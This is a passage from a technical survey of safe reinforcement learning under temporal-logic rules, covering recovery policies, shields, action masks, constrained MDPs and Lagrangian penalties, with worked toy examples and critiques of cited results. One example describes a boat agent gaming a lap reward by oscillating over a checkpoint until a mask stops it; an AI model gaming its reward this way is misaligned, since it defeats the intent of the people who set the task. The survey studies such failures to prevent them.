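An agent can avoid some early violations if it starts with records of earlier behaviour. Before the agent starts acting, *Recovery RL* (2020) uses logged transitions to train an estimate of the probability of a future violation. When the estimate is too high, a second policy takes over and tries to steer the agent back to safety. The log must contain violations, but it need not show the task being completed. This method could suit restraining bolts, because a bolt's author could run a new rule's automaton over old logs to mark the violations, if the logs recorded the relevant fluents.

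Recovery works only if the second policy can rescue the agent from the situations it gets into. *SafeExplorer* (2026) biases the main policy towards situations where recovery succeeds. With this bias, the robots left the designated safe region between 2.1 and 4.2 times less often than without it. For a simulated four-legged robot with an unreliable recovery policy, recovery succeeded after 91% of exits instead of 70%. For two robots with reliable recovery policies, the bias did not change the recovery rate. The counts come from one representative run of each version on each robot.

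Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, prove a limit that holds for every training episode. Their algorithm, SOOPER, begins with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on logged data. Before each action it checks whether

cost so far + γ^*t* *Q*(*s*, *a*) < *d*

where *d* is the limit and *Q*(*s*, *a*) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action *a* at step *t* and following the cautious policy from then on. If the check fails, the cautious policy takes over.

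The agent learns its new policy in a model of the world built from its own experience, so it can try dangerous behaviour without carrying it out in the real world. Episodes in the model end where the cautious policy would take over, and the agent receives a conservative estimate of the reward that policy would have got. It therefore has no incentive to avoid the takeover unless it can safely do better.

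With high probability, the expected discounted cost stays within the limit in every episode. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe, that the noise is Gaussian, that the model's error margins contain the true dynamics, and that the dynamics and costs change smoothly. A bolt's violation cost jumps from 0 to 1, so the theorem would apply only if a smooth cost replaced it.

In simulation, SOOPER stayed within its cost limit on all five tasks where the dynamics differed from those in pretraining. It also stayed within the limit when the cautious policy was learned from 2 million logged transitions. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the limit and ended with about twice the reward of its initial policy. These are limits on expected cost, so they allow occasional collisions.

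Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, work directly with an automaton. Their agent satisfies a formula with at least a chosen probability in every episode, including the first. The method requires knowing in advance which states each action can lead to and which of those are highly likely. The agent uses this information to compute a policy for reaching an accepting state. Before each episode, it chooses at random between following that policy and learning freely. If the required probability is 80% and the agent estimates with confidence that the policy succeeds at least 95% of the time, it follows the policy with probability 0.80/0.95, or about 84%, and otherwise learns freely.

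The method was tested on pickups and deliveries in an 8-by-8 grid, with 10 runs of 1,000 episodes. The success rate stayed close to the chosen level. The agent also earned more reward than an agent using the earlier method from *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021), which was more cautious than required. A level of 80% allows about 200 failures in 1,000 episodes. Further training will not necessarily reduce the failure rate, because the freely learned policy does not take the formula into account.

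### Proved bounds on the total

*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total violation over all of training. Each action has an average cost, which for a bolt could be its probability of breaking the rule. The total violation is the sum of every excess over a limit τ, so a low cost at one step cannot offset an excess at another. The bound requires that a safe policy exists, but the agent does not start with one.

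For *K* episodes of *H* steps, with *S* states and *A* actions, the total is with high probability at most of order

*H*√(*SAK*) + *S*²*AH*²

leaving out logarithmic factors. Once *K* is large enough for the first term to dominate, training for four times as long only doubles the bound, so the bound on the average per episode halves. If every action over the limit exceeds it by at least Δ, the first term becomes *SAH*/Δ and the total grows only with powers of log *K*.

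The 1/Δ comes from how the algorithm rules out actions. It treats an action as possibly safe until the action's average observed cost after *n* tries, minus an error margin of √(2ι/*n*), is above τ. The term ι grows with the logarithm of the problem's size. Ruling out an action therefore takes about 2ι/Δ² tries, each exceeding the limit by Δ, for a total excess of 2ι/Δ.

These numbers are large even for a small bolt. With 100 robot states, a three-state automaton, four actions, 100 steps per episode, 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence, ι is about 33. If τ is zero, the algorithm needs 67 tries to rule out an action that always breaks the rule, and it counts tries separately for each state and step. A single violation would prove that the action exceeds a limit of zero, but if every action carried some risk, an agent that discarded actions on that basis might have none left. The term *S*²*AH*²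 is 3.6 billion, the number of steps in 36 million episodes. The bound is therefore useful for showing how violations slow down, but not for predicting how many there will be.

Algorithms that start from a known safe policy can have stronger guarantees. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (2025) proves that its agent stays within the limit on expected cost in every episode and falls back on the safe policy only a logarithmic number of times. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy its agent executes while exploring is safe, even when the agent has several objectives. If a bolt contains only prohibitions, there is often an obvious safe policy. For example, a robot that serves nobody breaks neither the alcohol rule nor the rule of at most one drink. But if the robot has to bring each guest water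 before the speech, doing nothing breaks the rule, so someone has to supply a policy that already satisfies it.

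## Blocking forbidden actions instead of penalising them

A shield stops the robot from serving a second drink, so nobody has to work out how large the penalty for it should be. At the seven-step party, a bolt needed a penalty above 6. With a shield, the robot earns 1 from the first drink and cannot earn more. *VAM* (2026), a chess study that rules out some of the agent's moves, points out that penalising becomes equivalent to blocking as the penalty grows without bound, because the optimal policy then never takes the forbidden action. But that describes the policy at the end of training, and a shield also prevents violations during training.

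The action to block is obvious under the one-drink rule, but many other rules are violated only some time after an action that looks harmless. Whoever builds the shield therefore has to know where each action can lead.

### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) brought the method to reinforcement learning in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their construction starts from two automata. The first is a safety automaton, which enters a permanent error state as soon as a trace breaks the rule. The second is an abstraction of the environment, which describes what can happen after each action but not how likely it is. This abstraction must include every relevant event that can occur, and it may also include events that never do.

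Pairing the states of the two automata gives a game in which the agent chooses actions and the environment chooses any outcome that the abstraction allows. The agent loses if the rule is ever broken. An algorithm solves the game backwards, first marking every state in which the rule is already broken as lost. It then marks every state in which the environment can force a move to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The remaining states form the winning region, from which the agent can always avoid a violation. The shield blocks any action that could lead outside this region.

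Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and up to 1 litre flows out, so the level rises by at most 2. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. Suppose the valve has been closed for a while and the level is 94. Working backwards from an overflow at 100 gives:

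- **Open for two seconds, level 98.** The valve has to stay open for one more second, which can bring the level to 100. This state is lost.
- **Open for one second, level 96.** The valve has to stay open, and the next second can bring the level to 98. This state is lost too.
- **Closed, level 94.** Opening the valve can bring the level to 96, so the shield blocks it. The agent can still keep the valve closed, so level 94 is itself in the winning region.

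In the first second, the shield blocks the action that would lead to an overflow in the third. At level 93 the water could reach only 99, so the shield allows the valve to open. The whole game has 602 states.

The safety automaton could not do this alone, because the rule does not describe how fast water flows. A restraining bolt for the same tank would not need that description, but it would penalise the agent only when the tank overflowed.

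If the abstraction is correct, a shielded agent never breaks the rule, during training or afterwards. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in the modelled environment, the agent could no longer be sure of avoiding a violation afterwards. The proof does not cover events that the model leaves out. If 3 litres flowed in during one second, the construction would count the game as won for the agent, because the environment had broken the model's rules. In the simplified game, the shield would then allow every action from then on.

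Modelling can take little work when the environment is itself a program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model of a grid world from its code with a single command. In one of its test worlds, an adversary tries to catch the agent. The shield assumes worst-case behaviour from the adversary, so the agent can learn its task without having to learn to escape by trial and error.

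### Offering a list or correcting a choice

A pre-emptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before each choice. A post-posed shield checks the agent's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield works even with an agent that can no longer be trained, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

When a shield overrides an agent's choice, such as by keeping a valve closed when the agent chose to open it, the learning algorithm needs a rule for assigning the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues describe two options. The agent can record a penalty for the action it chose, and so learn to avoid it without ever having carried it out. Or it can assign the replacement action's reward to the action it chose, in which case it may keep choosing the unsafe action forever. The shield has to stay on in both cases, since even the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final policy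 is safe.

An agent can also submit a ranking of several actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. Learning still converges with either kind of shield if the algorithm would converge in an ordinary MDP, the agent can see the shield's state, and the shield's way of choosing replacements doesn't change over time.

The 2017 experiments covered two grid worlds, a simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank. In the smaller grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without crashing or staying on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The shielded robot reached the top score, but an unshielded robot with a large penalty for unsafe actions never did. In the larger grid world, which had a moving opponent, only a shielded robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the optimal path. The shielded car never crashed,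 while the unshielded one was still crashing when training ended. In Seaquest, the shield kept the submarine from running out of oxygen but made no difference to the score.

Each shield for the grid worlds, the car and the tank took at most two seconds to compute. The grid-world abstractions were exact, so those tests show only how a shield performs with a perfect model.

### When every action carries some risk

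A shield that blocks every action with any chance of a violation can leave the agent with almost nothing to do. It would also keep the self-driving car in the garage, just as a strict ranking does. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compared each action with the safest one available. For each action they computed the lowest probability of a violation that the agent could still achieve after taking it. Their shield allows the action if

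δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (risk of the safest action)

where δ lies between 0 and 1. If the safest action carries a 2% risk and δ is 0.5, the shield allows risks of up to 4%. The safest action always passes, so the agent is never left without a move. A fixed limit of, say, 1% would have blocked everything here.

They first learned how the ghosts in Pac-Man move by watching them in small mazes, then tested the shield on the game with a ten-step lookahead. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

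| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 by 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 by 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 by 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 by 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded. The shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute on a single thread. In a second test, a forklift shared narrow warehouse corridors with other vehicles. Shielding its decisions at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. Both tests used a simple learner and short training, so these figures measure how much faster a shielded agent learns, not how good an unshielded one could eventually become.

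A shield of this kind limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, show that several individually acceptable risks can add up to more than the designer wanted. They also prove that for every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a problem in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose, for example, that the host tosses a coin to send the robot to table one or table two. At either table the robot can behave or take an action that is certain to break a rule, and the host will accept a 50% chance of a violation. A robot that misbehaves at only one table is acceptable, but one that would misbehave at both is not. At table one, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done at table two. Blocking the action would interfere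 with an acceptable policy, but allowing it at both tables would let the unacceptable policy through.

Their alternative starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then adds choices the agent has tried to make, one at a time, as long as the worst policy the shield would allow stays within the risk limit. In a power-management problem with a limit of 5%, a reward-seeking agent had a 48% chance of reaching a bad state. A version of Jansen and colleagues' shield that permits a fixed increase in risk blocked nothing, so the chance stayed at 48%. The gradually built shield lowered it to 4.7% and allowed 84% of the agent's choices, while a classical shield lowered it to zero and allowed 77%.

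### Learned models and hidden facts

If the environment's probabilities are unknown, the designer can estimate them from samples, but estimates from small samples are unreliable. An action that caused no violation in 100 trials has an estimated risk of zero, yet its true risk could be as high as 3.6% at 95% confidence. After 10,000 trials without a violation, the bound falls to 0.04%. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds the shield from such bounds and assumes the worst probabilities consistent with the data.

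In tests on a media-streaming problem, a grid world and Pac-Man, shields based on the plain estimates often broke the safety limit when the number of samples was small or moderate. Shields based on the bounds stayed within the limit. They reduced the agent's reward, but by less as the number of samples grew. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the limit. Each safety figure comes from only 15 evaluation episodes, so the main evidence of safety is the proof. The method needs a simulator or old records because its samples have to cover every action in every state that matters for safety, including the dangerous ones.

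Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the limit and still admits every safe policy for the learned model. This is consistent with the result of Heck and colleagues, who ruled out what looks like the same combination, because Hamel-De le Court's agent has to declare in advance how it will divide its allowance of risk. Before the coin toss, the robot can assign the whole allowance to either table, leaving none for the other, but it cannot assign the whole allowance to both.

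An easier approach is to learn the model while the agent trains, as in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). The model is incomplete at first, so the shield prevents only some violations.

Facts that nobody can observe cause a different problem. The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) keeps a list of every state consistent with the observations so far, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. At the two doors, such a shield would block the left door if the light had been amber. If the bulb had been dead, it would block both doors, and the agent could only refuse to choose.

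For a pure prohibition, the model must include every transition that can occur, but it may include others. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must include exactly the transitions that can occur, though it still needs no probabilities. The goal matters because a shield that only forbids actions can lead the agent to a state where every action is blocked. The number of possible lists of states the agent might be in grows exponentially with the number of states that look alike. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) keeps this manageable by assembling the shield from smaller ones.

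A strict list of allowed actions is poorly suited to noisy sensors. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) uses the sensors' probabilities to make risky actions less likely instead of sorting actions into safe and unsafe. This avoids an all-or-nothing threshold, but the agent can still take a risky action.

### Masks that need no model

*Pure-Past Action Masking* (Varricchione, Alechina, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2024) presents the blocking method most similar to the restraining bolt. Each action has a formula about the past, and the agent may take the action only when its formula is true. The formulas use operators such as "yesterday" (at the previous step) and "since". As with a bolt, the fluents in these formulas can differ from the agent's own features. To express the one-drink rule, the formula for serving requires that the guest has never had a drink before.

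The designer of a mask does the planning ahead, so no game is needed. For the water tank, the mask allows the valve to open only if the level is at most 93 and the valve has been closed long enough. The designer has to supply the number 93, whereas the shield's algorithm finds it. In return, the mask takes little computation to run. It needs only the current fluents and the previous step's truth value for each part of each formula, so its memory grows in proportion to the length of the formulas. A shield's size can be doubly exponential in the length of its specification. Varricchione and colleagues prove that a mask can enforce anything a shield can, if the mask's fluents include the state of the shield's environment model.

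Masking also changes what the agent finds out. At the two doors, the memoryless agent with a bolt could do no better than refuse. A mask that reads *leftBanned* removes one door from the list of available actions, so the agent takes the other and earns 1. But the shortened list also reveals the hidden fact to the agent. The optimality proof makes this explicit by adding the truth values of the mask's formulas and all their parts, including the fluents they mention, to the agent's state. The proof is therefore better founded than Theorem 6, but masking loses the secrecy that a bolt can keep.

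Varricchione and colleagues compared the mask with a restraining bolt on the cocktail party task, using the learning settings from 2019. They ran each method ten times, with 4,000 episodes per run. The masked robot earned a higher median reward and was quicker to learn to complete all its deliveries, probably because it had fewer actions to try. It could not break the rule, whereas the robot with the bolt broke it a median of 164.5 times. If that figure covers a whole run, it is about one violation every 24 episodes. The count includes violations from random exploration, so it does not show how the finished policy behaved.

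The other experiment used a boat that should sail laps around a track but can get more reward by moving back and forth over a checkpoint. With a mask that allowed only moves consistent with the last checkpoint visited, the boat sailed proper laps. An ordinary Q-learner went back and forth and made no net progress. The printed formulas for the mask are incomplete. All four are false until the boat reaches a checkpoint, so a boat that started away from one could not move. The trained boat did move, so the program presumably handles the start separately. The theory assumes that at least one action is always permitted, and a mask's author has to check this.

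### Taking the shield away

A shielded agent has little reason to learn what the shield prevents. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) measured this effect in a two-player version of Snake, using an agent whose rewards encouraged risk-taking. The table gives wins in 1,000 games after training. In the last two rows, the agent also lost 100 points for each action the shield blocked. The strict shield blocked any action with more than a small risk of a collision, and the permissive one blocked only very dangerous actions.

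| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield and penalties | 741 | 925 |

The agent trained with the shield won about a fifth less often once the shield was removed. Penalties for blocked actions recovered some of the loss, but the agent that had trained without a shield and made its own mistakes still performed best when no shield was used.

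Adding a shield only after training can also hurt performance. In an earlier test with a simpler learner, two trained agents each played 100 games with the shield on. The one that had trained with the shield won 96, and the one that had trained without it won 54. The likely reason, according to *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), is that an agent trained without the shield may have learned a strategy that the shield keeps interrupting. A designer who intends to use a shield in operation should therefore train with it.

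Carr and colleagues report better results from withdrawing the shield gradually. Their agents learned to imitate the shield and kept most of its benefit. Gradual withdrawal can suit cases where the shield is overcautious and a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous. It does not guarantee safety, and Carr and colleagues observe that even fully trained agents sometimes act unsafely without a shield.

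### Choosing between a shield and a bolt

| | Restraining bolt | Shield | Pure-past mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the environment | The rough size of the task rewards | Every possible outcome of each action, and for probabilistic shields its likelihood | A safe condition for each action |
| Violations in training | The agent learns from them | None, or no more than a set probability for some designs | None |
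| Guarantee after training | Obedience only if the policy is optimal, the penalty is large enough and the agent is able to comply | The same as in training, while the shield stays on | The same as in training, while the mask stays on |
| Kinds of rule | Any LTLf or LDLf formula | Rules that a trace breaks at a definite step | Rules that the author can state as conditions on actions |
| Effect on task reward | The agent can give up obedience for reward | The best reward that the blocked actions leave possible | The same as for a shield |
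| Contrary-to-duty rules | A separate penalty for each rule | Only if the shield allows the first breach | Only if the mask allows the first breach |
| Wrong model | No model, but a poor simulator can mislead the agent | The guarantee lapses | A wrong condition lets violations through or blocks harmless actions |
| No safe action | The agent takes the violation that costs least | The designer has to supply a fallback, such as the least risky action | The theory excludes this case |

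Blocking suits the alcohol rule well because a single action breaks it, the sensors already detect the relevant facts, and the robot can always do something else. A mask enforces the rule from the first episode, with no model and no penalty to tune. A shield is worth the extra effort when danger builds up over several steps, as in the tank, or when a rule has a deadline. If the speech always starts at the same time, a shield can leave the robot free until there is just enough time to fetch the water, then allow only the actions that bring it. No shield can guarantee that the water arrives in time if the speech might start at any moment.

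Bolts are better suited than shields to rules that the agent sometimes has to break. A shield against dangerous areas would keep the merchant at home, whereas a bolt can impose a penalty of 5 for entering and let the merchant decide whether the trip is worth it. A bolt also works when nobody knows what each action might lead to, as long as violations during training are harmless.

A mask and a restraining bolt could also be combined in the merchant example. The merchant can always fulfil its duty to hand over the goods when attacked, so a mask could remove every action except *unload* in that situation. The bolt would keep its small penalty for entering dangerous areas. The merchant could then still reach the market but could never fight, so the bolt would no longer need its penalty of 120 for fighting.

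## Limiting expected violations with a constrained Markov decision process

The designer of a restraining bolt chooses a penalty and finds out after training how often the agent breaks the rule. A constrained MDP instead lets the designer set a limit on expected violations, and the learning algorithm looks for the highest task reward within that limit. A host who accepts a broken rule at one party in ten can set that rate as the limit, without working out which penalty would produce it.

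The states are those of the product MDP, so the agent still sees the automaton states next to its own. But the automaton's output no longer goes into the reward. It becomes a separate cost *c*, which is never negative, and the problem is to

maximise *R*(π) = *E*[Σ γ^*t* *r*ₜ] subject to *C*(π) = *E*[Σ γ^*t* *c*ₜ] ≤ *d*

where *E* is the average over the episodes that policy π produces and *d* is the limit. A bolt with several rules can have a cost and a limit for each. If the host set only one limit for all ten guests together, the robot could give every extra drink to the same guest.

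### What the cost counts

The same automaton can produce quite different costs. Three are natural for the one-drink rule:

- **Any violation.** The robot incurs a cost of 1 when the automaton first enters "violated", and nothing after that. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability that the robot breaks the rule during the party.
- **Number of violations.** The automaton returns to "one served" after each violation, so every drink after the first costs 1.
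- **Time in violation.** The automaton stays in "violated", and every step there costs 1, including the step at which the robot serves the second drink.

Take the seven-step party, where each drink earns 1, with a limit of 0.1 and no discounting.

| Cost | Best policy within the limit | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any violation | Serve seven drinks at one party in ten and one drink at the others | 1.6 |
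| Number of violations | Serve an average of 0.1 extra drinks per party, at any time | 1.1 |
| Time in violation | Serve an average of 0.1 extra drinks per party, always in the last steps | 1.1 |

Under the any-violation cost, once the robot has served a second drink, the next five add no further cost. This suits rules where the first breach does all the damage, such as a rule to keep a secret. The time cost gives the robot a reason to delay a violation until the party is nearly over, if it can tell the time. If the agent can end a violation, as when it has parked in front of a fire exit, the time cost also gives it a reason to do so quickly.

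### Why the best policy may be random

Suppose the agent has only two policies. The safe one earns 1 and never breaks the rule, and the risky one earns 3 and always breaks it. The limit on the probability of a violation is 0.1. If the agent follows the risky policy in a fraction *p* of episodes, it earns 1 + 2*p* on average and breaks the rule with probability *p*. The best choice is *p* = 0.1, which earns 1.2 on average.

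No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. With a penalty λ, the risky policy is worth 3 − λ and the safe one is worth 1, so the agent always takes the risk if λ is below 2 and never does if λ is above 2. If λ is exactly 2, both policies and every mixture of them are worth the same, so the agent has no reason to prefer *p* = 0.1 to *p* = 0.9.

The standard way to solve a larger problem with known transition probabilities also shows how much randomness the agent needs. Each unknown μ(*s*, *a*) is the expected number of times the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The agent has to leave each state as often as it enters it, which gives one linear equation per state. Reward and cost are both weighted sums of the μ's, so the problem is a linear program. Without a limit, the linear program has a solution with one action per state. Each limit adds one constraint and at most one extra action,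 so an agent with one limit needs to randomise in at most one state.

*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (Xuan and Wang, 2026) reports this pattern on a 4-by-5 grid with two automata. The robot had to visit A and then B as often as possible, while reaching C with at least a set probability. The way to B and C ran between traps that the robot could slip into. The best policy randomised in a single cell, and raising the required probability of reaching C changed only the probabilities used in that cell.

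Sometimes the agent has to randomise once, at the start, instead of at every step. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) gives an example in which the agent can stay where it is forever or leave, and leaving can end at the goal or in an unsafe state. The best policy leaves with a total probability of 0.2. The agent can achieve this by choosing at the start, with probability 0.8, to stay forever. It cannot do so by randomising at every step, because any positive chance of leaving, repeated forever, makes leaving certain. With discounting, randomising state by state is enough.

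A host may reasonably dislike a robot that decides at random whether to follow the rules on a given night. Requiring a deterministic policy in the two-policy example means choosing the safe one and losing 0.2 in reward.

### Learning the penalty

Most learning algorithms for constrained MDPs turn the limit back into a penalty and adjust the penalty during training. They use the Lagrangian

*L*(π, λ) = *R*(π) − λ(*C*(π) − *d*)

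where the number λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is zero or more. For a fixed λ, the policy that maximises *L* is the one a bolt with penalty λ would produce. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α(*C* − *d*))

so the penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often the most practical way to train constrained policies.

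In the two-policy example, suppose λ starts at 0, α = 0.3, and the agent switches to the better policy immediately. It takes the risk for eight rounds, and λ rises by 0.27 a round to 2.16. It then plays safe, and λ falls by 0.03 a round to 1.98. After that, the agent repeats a ten-round cycle in which one risky round raises λ to 2.25 and nine safe rounds bring it back to 1.98.

Averaged over a cycle, the agent breaks the rule 10% of the time and earns 1.2, exactly as it should. But in any given round it either always breaks the rule or never does, so a designer who stops training and keeps the latest policy gets an agent that does one or the other. The designer has to save policies from several rounds and choose among them at random, or use an algorithm that learns a randomized policy directly.

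Real agents also take time to respond to changes in λ. If this one needed 20 more rounds to give up the risky policy after λ first passed 2, λ would climb to 7.56 and then take 186 safe rounds to fall below 2 again. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) identifies one cause of such delays. If a single Q-network predicts reward minus λ times cost, a large change in λ makes all its predictions wrong, and correcting them is slow. Separate estimates for reward and cost, like those in the ordered normative bolt of Neufeld and colleagues, avoid this problem.

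According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers widely recognise this instability even with only one multiplier. Most proposed fixes change the update. *CSPO* (2026) scales the correction by how sensitive the cost is to changes in the policy, so that the agent doesn't overshoot. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering that estimates and compensates for disturbances.

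Adjusting the penalty can still be better than fixing it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared five fixed multipliers with an adaptive one when training a simulated drone, with costs scaled so that the limit is 1. In one setting, the fixed multipliers gave costs of 18.18, 16.52, 2.47, 0 and 0. Three exceeded the limit and two used none of it, which is the same all-or-nothing behaviour as in the two-policy example. The adaptive multiplier ended within the limit, at 0.23.

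### Early work with temporal rules

*Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) builds the cost function from an automaton in three stages. A translator turns each step of the environment into a symbol, the automaton reads the symbol and changes state, and a table assigns a cost to the new state. The agent also receives the automaton state as an input. One of the paper's rules forbids dithering, defined as moving left, right, left, right in succession (or the reverse).

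Such a cost is zero until the rule is broken, which gives the agent little to learn from. Quint and colleagues therefore added a term for getting closer to a violation:

*c*′ = *c* + β(γΦ(*q*′) − Φ(*q*))

The function Φ is close to 1 in automaton states that usually lead to a violation soon, and close to 0 in safe states. A term based on Φ raises the agent's cost when it moves towards a violation and lowers it when it backs away. Over an episode these terms cancel except for the first and last values of Φ, but those can still change the total cost, so a designer should check the limit against the original cost.

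They tested an expected cost limit of 25 in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards to avoid. Both agents adjusted a multiplier, but only one saw the automaton state. The agent that saw it accumulated less cost over training in 11 of the 12 tasks. In one task where a wheeled robot pushes a box, its violations at the end of training were 3% of an unconstrained agent's, compared with 39% for the agent without the automaton state, but its task return was also lower (74% against 88%).

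Quint and colleagues count six tasks in which seeing the automaton state improved both return and cost. Their figures support this count for the cost accumulated over training, but the number is four for violations at the end of training. The rule was also a weak test of automata, since touching a hazard is a violation whatever happened before. The automaton state mainly gave the agent a simplified measure of its distance to the nearest hazard.

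Their tests on Atari games and simulated robots used fixed penalties and set no limit on violations. In Breakout, a penalty for letting the paddle stray too far from the ball cut violations from 13.4 to 6.2 per 100 steps and raised the score from 272 to 315, because staying near the ball is good play. For a simulated running robot, larger penalties steadily reduced dithering, from 81 violations per episode to 17, while reward rose from 1,459 to 2,524 and then dropped to 639. To enforce a limit of zero violations, they removed forbidden actions instead, as a mask does.

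*Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses "constraint" differently. Its method finds the policies with the highest possible probability of satisfying a formula, then picks the one with the lowest cost among them, without setting a limit *d*. Satisfying the formula always takes priority over cost, so in the two-policy example the method would choose the safe policy and earn 1.

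An example in the paper shows why the cost should come from an automaton. A computer can send packets by two routes. On the first, a hacker reads every packet and passes it on; on the second, the hacker steals packets with probability *p* and otherwise leaves them alone. If the designer can attach costs only to the outcomes "received" and "stolen", the second route has the lower expected cost only if a received packet costs more than a stolen one, which is absurd. An automaton for "the packet is always safe" records that someone read the packet, so the any-violation cost is 1 for the first route and *p* for the second.

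Voloshin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, their algorithm comes close to the best satisfaction probability and the best cost. The proof assumes a simulator that can sample any action in any state, and a known lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Without that bound, no amount of data would be enough to guarantee this result, because their formulas concern traces that never end.

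### Recent methods and what they guarantee

In *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give each rule an automaton, a cost and a multiplier. A requirement to reach some goal keeps adding cost until the agent fulfils it, a version of the time cost. They prove that training approaches a neighbourhood of a stationary point, where small changes to the policy or the multiplier no longer help. But the part of the bound that concerns the limit contains a term that never shrinks and is of the order of the largest possible gap between the cost and the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that the trained agent meets the limit.

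Their results in one simulated navigation test are no more reassuring. Two versions of the method had wall-hit rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, compared with 6.0% for an ordinary multiplier method and 3.7% for an agent with no constraint. With three training runs each, these differences are too small to distinguish from random variation. Wall hits also measure rule-breaking only indirectly, because the automata penalised breaking temporal rules and the environment penalised hitting walls separately.

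*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) replaces the sum of costs with the lowest safety score in the episode. Each step gets a score between −1 and 1, which is negative if the step breaks the rule that applies in the current automaton state. The agent learns to predict the lowest score still to come, and takes the most rewarding action for which that prediction is above zero. Predicting whether anything will go wrong is easier than predicting a long sum. On simulated tasks with safety rules, the agent succeeded in 75.4% of episodes. With a discounted sum of costs instead, and the best of four limits on that sum, it succeeded in 4.6%.

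They prove that the method converges to the optimal solution when states and actions are finite and the learning rates decrease suitably. They add that the final policy never breaks the rule if that is possible. This is true in a deterministic environment, but the formal constraint applies only to the expected value of the lowest score. If an action leads to a lowest score of −1 with probability 0.4 and 1 otherwise, the expected value is 0.2, so the action is allowed even though it breaks the rule 40% of the time.

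Wagner and colleagues give the clearest guarantee for limiting the probability of a violation. Their agent must reach a goal while avoiding a violated state with at least a set probability. The algorithm returns a random choice between deterministic policies that is within ε of both the limit and the best achievable success rate. The number of simulator samples it needs for each state-action pair grows as *B*/ε², where *B* bounds the expected time before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour. With *B* = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is a million samples per pair, before constants and logarithms. They also prove that no method can do substantially better.

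### Averages that hide violations

A limit on the average number of violations does not limit the violations in any particular episode. The agent that tosses a coin at the start meets its limit of 0.1, but at one party in ten the result of the toss makes it certain to break the rule.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) illustrates how much damage can vary between episodes. At each step, the agent can go left, which brings both reward and damage, or stop. With a limit *c* on expected damage, the best policy that looks only at the current state goes left with probability *c*/(1 + *c*). For *c* = 5, one episode in six has no damage and about 13% have more than 10. A policy that counts the damage and stops when it reaches 5 earns the same average reward and never exceeds the limit.

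Whether limiting an expected cost also limits a probability depends on what the cost counts. With the any-violation cost and no discounting, the expected cost equals the probability of at least one violation. The expected number of violations is at least as large as that probability, so limiting the number to 0.1 also limits the probability to 0.1. A limit on the average over time steps is much weaker. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) replaces a probability limit with a limit of this kind and acknowledges that meeting it is necessary but not sufficient for safety. If a rule has to hold at 99% of steps on average, every 100-step party can include a violation.

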